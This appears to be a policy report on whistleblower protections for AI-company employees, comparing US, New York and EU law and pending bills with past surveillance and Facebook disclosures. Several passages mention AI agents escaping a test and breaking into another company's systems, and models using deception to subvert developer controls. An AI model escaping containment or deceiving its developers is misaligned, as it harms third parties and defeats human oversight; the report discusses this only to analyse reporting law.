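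Employees also have to worry about trade secrets, since a useful report about an AI model may well contain some. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Someone in New York who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore be protected from dismissal but still, in theory, be sued over the secrets in the report.

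In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. According to Kodama and Chen, it protects employees whose contracts are under EU law, so it does little for most staff in San Francisco. Regulators must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have made a broader promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise covers dangers as well as breaches, but it is made to the European Commission, and an employee in California probably could not sue over it.

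### An escape that nobody reported

Suppose an employee knows that AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, and that their employer has told no one. Nobody was hurt, and the work was not classified.

The employee would first need to know whether the company's silence was illegal. Under SB 53, most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An escape that harmed nobody would count only if the model had used deception to subvert the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the company may have had no duty to report it. The company might still have broken SB 53 if its published framework promised to report such events, or if it had told the public that its tests were secure. The break-in might also have violated computer crime laws, although these usually require a person to have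 intended it.

The table shows when each set of rules would protect the employee. The last column is a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Recipient | California | New York | Securities law | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Suspected violation, or catastrophic danger if the employee handles such risks | Suspected violation, or substantial and specific danger | Suspected shareholder fraud at a listed company | Suspected breach of EU law | Suspected violation, or substantial and specific danger |
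| State attorney general | Suspected violation, or catastrophic danger if the employee handles such risks | Suspected violation or danger, usually after telling the employer | No | No, but EU and national regulators qualify | Probably |
| Congress | Unclear, though testimony to an inquiry about a violation qualifies | Suspected violation or danger, usually after telling the employer | Suspected shareholder fraud at a listed company | No | Suspected violation, or substantial and specific danger |
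| Independent evaluator | No | No | No | No | No |
| Journalist | No | No | No | If regulators fail to act or the danger is imminent | No |

California's SB 53 protects employees who go to a "federal authority" about a danger, but it doesn't define the term, and LawAI thinks it may not include members of Congress. An employee in California would therefore be safer going to the state attorney general, while one in New York could go to either the attorney general or Congress.

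EU protection might also depend on which model escaped. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. In the Hugging Face break-in, one of the models was already on sale and another was a prototype.

These rules would have done little to protect the best-known AI insiders. Jacob Coxon published his warning on X, where no US whistleblower law would have protected it. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, and the table lists no protection for that anywhere. William Saunders spoke to Congress about weak security at OpenAI, but unless the weakness broke a law, his protection would have depended on where he worked.

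### Evaluators and journalists

Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that any law protects employees' contacts with private safety groups, and has also argued against protecting them. Bullock and Arnold call it sensible that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger only when employees make them to government officials or inside the company. They argue that a broader law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. LawAI adds that a rival could obtain a model by hiring someone with access to it, and that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it.

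These are strong reasons not to protect every leak, but they apply less well to disclosures made to evaluators. METR does not sell competing models, and developers already give it confidential access. It also has expertise that a state attorney general's office may lack. For this reason, the 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for an anonymous route to a suitable independent organisation. If employees may tell an evaluator only what the company has approved, the evaluator can miss the problem the company wants to hide.

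Ganz and Koch want the law to protect evaluators who report what they find, which SB 53 does not do. They advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States because they consider such protection unprecedented there. But the federal whistleblower law provides a precedent, although it covers only government employees and so cannot protect staff at private AI companies. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some long flights to save money. Members of Congress complained, and the agency dropped the plan within a day. It later fired MacLean, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law could protect his disclosure.

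A narrower law might satisfy both sides by protecting confidential reports to approved evaluators that have agreed to guard trade secrets, but not disclosures to journalists or informal contacts. In September 2026, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which could make this easier. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these laws as setting up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

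For now, an employee who is unsure can talk to a lawyer, one of the recipients the trade-secrets law names. AIWI also runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask technical experts questions without revealing confidential information.

### Proposals in Congress

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with three senators from each party as co-sponsors. The bill would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI employees nationwide. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model, which is close to what Saunders described. Employees could not sign these rights away in a contract. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would remain unprotected.

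In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this bill the strongest of the federal proposals. They note that the same standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face escape and warned the government would have had a much better claim under the bill than under current law.

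| Proposal | What it would add | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for AI employees who report serious dangers | Not passed |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill, June 2026 | Nearly the same protection, extended to contractors | Congress had not finished the defence bill |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Whistleblower protection within a wider AI law | Released as a discussion draft in June 2026, not passed |
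| Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631) | Stronger protection for people working on government contracts | House debated it on 30 November and postponed the vote |

The defence bill is probably the best chance for the AI protections, because Congress passes one every year. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed the amendment, but it would have to survive the final negotiations. Other AI legislation had made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to speed up two AI safety bills. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

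The Great American AI Act could leave some employees worse off. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Californian staff might lose the reporting duties that make many disclosures protected. Whether they would still gain overall would depend on what section 113 gave them. In July Representative Jay Obernolte and others put the draft's rules for the most advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments as the main provisions, so it is unclear whether the new bill includes the whistleblower section.

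### Classified and defence work

If the escape happened during classified work, the employee could not safely report it to most of the recipients in the table. A state attorney general, an evaluator or the employee's manager may lack clearance, and giving them classified details could be a crime under the Espionage Act. The employee would have to report to a cleared official, such as an inspector general, or follow the procedures for giving classified information to Congress. The trade-secrets immunity would not protect the employee, and the EU directive doesn't cover classified information.

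SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activities. The Pentagon could therefore sign a contract with a developer that overrides some of California's protections, and an employee might not be allowed to read the contract to check whether it does.

Employees who do unclassified defence work may have more protection than their colleagues. Federal law already protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who manage the contract or a responsible person at the company. An AI developer's engineer on an unclassified Pentagon project may therefore already have the federal protection for reporting dangers that Grassley wants for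 everyone else in the industry. Work for the intelligence agencies falls under a separate, weaker system.

S. 4631 would extend the contractor rules to retaliation ordered by a federal employee, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). This could matter if the Pentagon pressed a developer to remove a critic from a project. During the House debate, Glenn Grothman, a Republican, said an inspector general had found that missing protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. The House considered an amended version, so the Senate would have to approve it again.

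Another Senate bill, from October, would require large AI contractors to report more to the Defense Department (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). This would help employees indirectly, because a company that left an escape out of its reports would be breaking a rule.

### Evidence from other industries

No studies have yet examined whether whistleblower laws change what AI developers do. Evidence from other industries is fairly encouraging about rewards and internal reporting systems, but less so about legal protection alone.

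In 2007, law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints. Labor Department investigators ruled for employees in 3.6% of cases, and the department's judges did so in 6.5% of appeals. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly found that officials often rejected complaints on narrow legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or the wrong type of employer. SB 53's uncertain definition of a covered employee therefore looks like a serious problem.

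Employees seem to report more when retaliation would cost them less money. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used differences in unemployment benefits between states and over time, and found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator when benefits rose. Those benefits replace a useful part of wages in the ordinary workplaces they studied, but would replace very little of an AI engineer's pay.

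Rewards have better evidence behind them. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million, although a few enormous awards raise that figure. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the programme cut the likelihood of fraud by 12–22%. The rewards applied to every listed company at once, so their comparison group was companies that already faced similar state reward laws because public pension funds held their shares. Fraud fell more at companies for which the rewards were new. The method is reasonable, but it relies on detected fraud, and companies with many pension fund investors may differ in other ways.

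Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and usually keeps 15–30% of what the government recovers. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied several thousand of these suits, using court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers in different parts of the country could expect to gain. Larger incentives led to more suits, and the government investigated these suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share. Critics of such rewards expect them to attract frivolous cases, but if the extra suits had mostly been frivolous, those shares should have fallen. The study is better evidence that rewards expose fraud than that they prevent it.

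An AI employee could use the False Claims Act if, for example, a developer lied to the Pentagon about the security of a model it was selling. The Act would not help an employee report a danger that cost the government nothing. A reward based on SB 53's penalties would also be fairly small. At the SEC's award rates of 10–30%, the maximum $1 million penalty would yield $100,000 to $300,000, compared with the roughly $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill, the reward would have been $1 million to $3 million.

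The best evidence on internal reporting is from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). They obtained more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through hotlines and similar systems run by one large provider. An increase of one standard deviation in use of these systems, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

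This suggests that a busy hotline usually means a company hears about problems early, not that it has more misconduct. But this is only a correlation, and a well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so forcing a badly run one to install a hotline might achieve little. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

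Ganz and Koch cite a figure that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The 40% figure closely matches surveys of professional fraud examiners, who count tips from customers and suppliers as well as employees. Even if every tip had come from an employee, the figure would show only that insiders know a lot. It wouldn't show that they spoke up because they were legally protected.

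### Who can act on a report

In finance and government contracting, reports go to agencies that can demand documents, impose penalties or take a company to court. These powers may explain much of the reward programmes' success. There is often no such agency to receive a report about an AI danger that breaks no law. According to LawAI, California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 can therefore protect an employee from being fired for a report even when no agency can act on it.

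The same problem exists inside companies. According to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, summarised by Lau and colleagues, OpenAI employees had warned executives that model tests were poorly supervised, but the executives set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. Protection from retaliation would not have changed that decision, but an outside body with the power to delay a test or a release might have.

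AI employees are in a better position when a law may have been broken. California's attorney general was able to subpoena OpenAI over its agents, and an employee with inside knowledge could make such an investigation much more effective. In Europe, the AI Office has a dedicated whistleblower channel and, since August 2026, a law to enforce. It is probably the most useful place for an AI employee to report a breach of EU rules, though most of the people with that information work in the United States.

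Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts, deadlines for replying and published figures on what it does with the reports. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports that employees make under SB 53. Researchers have so far had to work from cases that became public, and these summaries could give them a first count of the rest.

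## How far the surveillance record carries over to AI developers

Until California publishes its first summaries, forecasts about AI disclosures have to rely on older cases, most of which involved a government. Facebook is the best check on whether the government cases apply to a private company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released a large set of the company's internal documents, and by 2026 juries had ruled on some of the conduct described in them.

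### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen worked at Facebook from June 2019 to May 2021, at first on a team that dealt with election interference. *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents* (Pascual, 2026) reports that she left with 21,000 internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories in September 2021, and her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, and later that month a group of other outlets began publishing their own articles.

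Many of the documents were Facebook's own research, including a finding that its Instagram app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the coverage misrepresented its studies.

Facebook made one quick concession later that September when it stopped work on a version of Instagram for children, which was fairly easy to give up because it had not launched. Fortune (2021) reported that the company otherwise mostly defended its choices instead of trying to fix the problems. It renamed itself Meta in late October and later introduced separate accounts for teenagers with stronger privacy settings, but child-safety experts and some former employees considered these features cosmetic.

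Congress held hearings but passed none of the main bills. In 2022, the leaders of the subcommittee that heard Haugen's testimony introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote. In September 2025, after two more former Meta researchers had testified, the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) was still calling for legislation.

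The courts achieved much more. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that state attorneys general began a joint investigation after the 2021 articles. Attorneys general from 41 states sued Meta in 2023, and thousands of families also sued. Pascual writes that Haugen's evidence helped many parents "connect the dots." In spring 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a case about a young woman's addiction.

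On 26 August 2026, a week into a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. It also promised daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours and stronger age checks. The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Hong (2026) calculates in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* that it is 1.17% of Meta's market value. The promises may cost Meta more than the payment if children spend less time on its apps, but nobody has yet had time to check whether Meta keeps its promises.

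Haugen deserves only part of the credit. Rachel Lanier, a lawyer for the young woman in Los Angeles, described the trial evidence to senators in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026). Some of it came from YouTube, where Haugen never worked, and one exhibit was a Meta group chat from October 2023, more than two years after she left. Plaintiffs usually get such records through discovery, in which a court makes each side hand over relevant material. Two other former insiders testified. One, Arturo Béjar, said he had brought Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, data about harm and got no response. Haugen's documents probably mattered most because they gave people a reason to investigate and sue.

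Two months before the settlement, Haugen said things had become worse since her disclosure. But that October she called helping whistleblowers the best hope of reining in AI, according to KUAR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026).

### The cases compared

The table compares Facebook with the main surveillance and AI cases. The cost entries and several of the legality entries are rough judgements.

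| Case | Evidence | Law already broken? | Injured party able to sue? | Body with subpoena power involved? | Sunset clause? | Could the organisation fix it alone? | Cost of the fix | Did conduct change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army files on civilians, 1970 | First-hand account | Unclear | No | Senate | No | Yes | Low | Yes, within about a year |
| CIA domestic spying, 1974 | Unnamed sources | Probably | Rarely | Congress | No | Yes | Low | Mostly ended before the disclosure |
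| NSA wiretapping, 2005 | Unnamed sources | Probably | Not in practice | Congress | Not at first | Yes | High | Little, and Congress later authorised much of it |
| AT&T's secret room, 2006 | Documents | Never decided | Yes, until 2008 | Courts only | No | Doubtful | High | None known |
| NSA phone records, 2013 | Documents | Yes | Yes | Congress | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes, after two and a half years |
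| Section 702, 2013 | Documents | Mostly not | Rarely in the US, more easily in Europe | Congress | Yes | No | High | Collection grew, but FBI searches later fell |
| Tapped data-centre links, 2013 | Documents | Unclear | Not tested | None needed | No | Yes | Low | Yes, within months |
| Facebook, 2021 | Documents | Disputed until 2026 | Yes | Congress and states | No | Yes | High | Little before the 2026 settlement |
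| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Documents | Alleged | Probably | None before the change | No | Yes | Low | Yes, within a week |
| OpenAI safety warnings, 2024 | Warning | None identified | No | Senate | No | Partly | High | No clear change |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Warning | None identified | No | New York City Council | No | Partly | High | More access for evaluators, partly for other reasons |

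Conduct clearly changed after four of these disclosures: the Army files, the phone records, the data-centre links and the exit agreements. In all four, the fix was cheap and the organisation could have made it on its own. Documents seem to have helped, since conduct clearly changed in three of the six cases that had them and one of the five that did not. Whether the conduct was illegal was a poor predictor of whether it changed. The NSA's wiretapping probably broke the law and largely continued, while Google and Yahoo encrypted their links without waiting for anyone to decide whether the tapping was legal.

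The Facebook case is the best example of a disclosure leading to an expensive change. People could sue, state attorneys general could demand evidence, and the company faced a jury. Even so, a settlement took almost five years.

The pattern that organisations give up practices they lose little by ending is less convincing than it looks, because it is easy to judge the loss small after the practice has ended. In June 2013 the NSA's director was defending the phone records programme as a protection against terrorism. Anyone filling in the table that month might well have rated the loss from ending it as "high", and the programme would then have counted against the pattern. Its low value became clear only after outsiders had examined it.

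The table also has far too few cases to separate the features from each other. Even with only two possible values each, seven features would give 128 combinations, and the table has 11 rows. Three of those rows come from Edward Snowden's files, so they are not independent, and the table includes only cases that people remember. It can suggest what to look for in future cases, but it can't show how much any feature matters.

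### Why AI may be harder

Many AI disclosures are forecasts, which is their biggest difference from the surveillance disclosures. Snowden released an order that a judge could read and compare with a statute. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI will escape human control by the end of the decade, and a company can sincerely dispute the odds.

Facebook falls somewhere in between, because the alleged harm was already happening but its cause was hard to prove. In May 2020 the company was considering whether to lift a ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Its vice-president of product design emailed Zuckerberg to ask him to keep some protection for teenagers, although "hard data to prove causal harm" might not exist for many years. He lifted the restrictions, and six years later her email was evidence in the Los Angeles trial.

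A written warning inside an AI developer could have a similar delayed effect. It might change nothing when someone sends it, but make it much harder for the company to claim ignorance after an accident. That would help victims of a moderate harm get compensation. It would do little against the kind of catastrophe Coxon described, since a court can only act afterwards.

AI insiders can also disclose things that have already happened, such as a suppressed test result, an agent's unreported escape or a broken safety promise. These are recorded acts, just as the collection of phone records was. The best-known AI warnings have mostly been about the future, but a single set of documents could change that.

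The lack of a statute is another obstacle, because an investigator may have no violation to pursue even if the insider is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress wrote whistleblower protections for finance after the Enron fraud and again after the 2008 crisis, and they want Congress to protect AI staff before a comparable disaster. Their argument is reasonable, but the history they cite suggests that Congress will probably act only after one.

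Competition also gives AI developers more to lose from restraint. When the NSA gave up its bulk phone records, no rival agency was waiting to collect them. An AI developer that delays a model may lose its customers to a company that doesn't. Facebook had competitors too, and litigation partly dealt with this by reaching more than one company, including YouTube in Los Angeles. A US law could also bind competing American AI developers, but it would have less power over foreign ones.

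It is unclear whether disclosures are less effective against companies than against governments. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and freedom of information laws don't usually cover private firms. But a company can't claim the state secrets privilege, which the government used to fight the AT&T lawsuit. Meta had to rely on weaker protections, such as the confidentiality of legal advice. Outsiders may therefore find it easier to get evidence from an AI developer than from the NSA, except about the developer's classified government work.

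### Why the comparison may be too gloomy

AI employees who speak out rarely risk prison. If fear of prosecution kept many intelligence employees quiet, more AI insiders may come forward than the surveillance record suggests. More disclosures would give outsiders more chances to get good evidence, though the disclosures would not necessarily be more effective.

Employees with scarce skills also have collective power that NSA staff never had. Platformer recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to quit. Few disclosures have changed a company's direction so quickly. But the employees used their power to bring Altman back, partly because their equity could be worth millions under him. The same power could slow a company down only if employees agreed with a discloser about safety and cared enough to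 risk that money.

Moving to another developer is a weaker form of pressure, because the old employer loses a skilled person but a rival gains one. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

Meta's customers, the advertisers, evidently did not leave in large numbers after Haugen's disclosure, as its revenue grew from about $118 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2025. However, the harm described in the documents did not fall on advertisers. An AI developer's business customers would have a better reason to leave if its agents broke into their systems or leaked their data. Investors could also react if a developer had misled them about safety, particularly once it is publicly traded. Neither group has much reason to punish a company for a risk that falls mainly on other people.

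The strongest reason for optimism is that investigators are already asking questions. Christopher Pyle had to publish his article about the Army before senators held hearings, and Haugen's disclosure came before the states' investigation. An AI employee with records of agent escapes could take them straight to California's attorney general without first persuading the public. This option would be much less useful to a researcher who thinks a lawful training run is too dangerous.

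### Harm from disclosures

Disclosures can also make AI less safe. A document that describes how a developer protects its models could help someone steal them, and a technical report could save a competitor months of work. Some of the information at issue in OpenAI's October 2026 firings reportedly concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which might be useful to a thief whatever the employees intended. There is little public evidence on whether a whistleblower's disclosure has ever helped someone steal a model.

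Disclosers can reduce the risk by choosing what to release and to whom. Haugen gave her documents to selected reporters to avoid the harm of an unredacted mass release, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. As a result, the media left many details about hate speech and misinformation unreported. William Saunders told senators that OpenAI engineers could bypass access controls but did not publish instructions. Such restraint protects a company's security but leaves outsiders with less to check.

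A more serious and better-supported objection is that companies respond to leaks by keeping less information or sharing it with fewer people. In October 2021 Facebook restricted access to internal discussion groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. It told staff that leaks reduced the "effectiveness, efficiency, and morale" of the teams working on those problems, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. In 2024 OpenAI's Joshua Achiam predicted a similar response, that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings.

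The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Jason Sattizahn, a Meta researcher from 2018 to 2024. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he told senators that the company responded to Haugen by giving its lawyers control over sensitive research. By his account:

- Lawyers had to approve research plans, data and reports on subjects such as safety and young people.
- The company used outside contractors to hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.
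- After a study of Meta's virtual-reality headsets found widespread harassment, it removed questions about emotional harm from later research because it did not "want" the data.
- It told him to erase evidence that children using the headsets in Germany had received sexual demands.

In written answers to the senators, Sattizahn (2025) added that Meta's lawyers had edited almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

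Court records support part of this account. In October 2025, a D.C. Superior Court judge examined four documents in which Meta researchers described lawyers' advice about studies of teenagers. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* quotes lawyers telling researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their work. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought the advice to obscure its liability, and ordered the company to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud or other misconduct.

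Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Business groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that the ruling threatened routine advice about reducing legal risk. Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) reports that another judge, in California, declined to apply the same crime-fraud exception to certain Meta research documents. In July 2026 an appeals court left the Washington order in place, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

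It is also hard to tell how much the leak contributed to these restrictions. The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after families had begun suing Meta, so the lawyers may have been reacting to the lawsuits. But the new limits on discussion groups came within weeks of the first articles, and Sattizahn says the controls on research began that autumn. The leak probably contributed to both the limits and the controls, partly by encouraging the lawsuits.

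People wrote things down and spoke out despite the controls. In the October 2023 group chat, Meta employees wrote frankly that the core algorithm was aimed at increasing teenagers' use of the product. The documents in the Washington case exist because researchers recorded what the lawyers had told them. Five other current and former employees joined Sattizahn's disclosure in 2025.

Similar restrictions could do more damage at an AI developer, because only its own staff may be able to test an unreleased model. If managers fear that a worrying result will leak, they might not run the test. Legal duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents make it harder to skip tests, though they don't cover every useful one. Confidential reports to regulators and evaluators would also help, since they could reveal a problem while giving managers less reason to fear publicity. The risk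 that leaks will increase secrecy is a good argument for creating these confidential channels but a weaker one for staying silent, because an organisation that responds to a leak by hiding or discarding evidence of harm may not have been using that evidence well before.

### Predictions

The comparison supports some conditional predictions about AI disclosures. The time limits are judgements, chosen so that people can check the results.

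| If | Then | Cases behind it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents expose a practice that is hard to defend, cheap to drop and under one developer's control | The developer commits to dropping it within three months | OpenAI's exit agreements, Yahoo's promise to encrypt its links | Two developers keep such a practice for six months after journalists authenticate the documents |
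| An insider warns, without documents, about a risk common to all leading developers | Hearings and statements follow, but no developer delays a major model alone | The 2024 right-to-warn letter, Coxon's resignation | A developer delays a major model by at least three months because of the warning, while its rivals continue |
| Documents suggest that a developer broke the law, and the fix is expensive | An official investigation begins within six months, but a binding change takes at least two years | Facebook, with some support from the phone records case | Most such disclosures lead to no investigation, or a court order or settlement forces the change within a year |
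| A disclosure creates pressure for a federal law, but no deadline forces a vote | Congress passes no new binding limits on developers within two years | The Army files, Facebook | Congress passes such limits within two years without a deadline or a major disaster |
| A large set of internal documents leaks | The developer restricts staff access to safety research within six months | Facebook | Staff or outside evaluators confirm a year later that access is as wide as before |

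The prediction that developers will make cheap fixes has the best support, because similar things happened at companies in different industries. It is also the easiest to defend after it fails, because if a developer refused to drop a practice, someone could always decide that the fix must have been expensive. To test the prediction fairly, people would have to record their estimate of the cost before the developer responds.

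The prediction about warnings is more likely to fail. It rests on only two cases, and neither happened under a government that required developers to slow down together. Another serious incident could also lead a company to delay a model just after an employee resigned. It would then be hard to tell whether the warning caused the delay, unless the company's records showed that its plans had changed before the incident.

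A correct forecast that Congress will not pass a statute would be little evidence about the effect of disclosures, since most bills on any subject fail. Two years without a statute also would not prove that a disclosure had failed, because FISA became law almost four years after Seymour Hersh's story about the CIA.

The prediction that AI developers will restrict staff access to internal information after a leak rests almost entirely on evidence from Facebook. OpenAI's firings are too disputed to count as a second case. Outsiders can now test the prediction more easily than they could at Facebook. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's could compare which safety documents and discussion groups staff can open before and after a leak, provided the developer lets them publish their findings.
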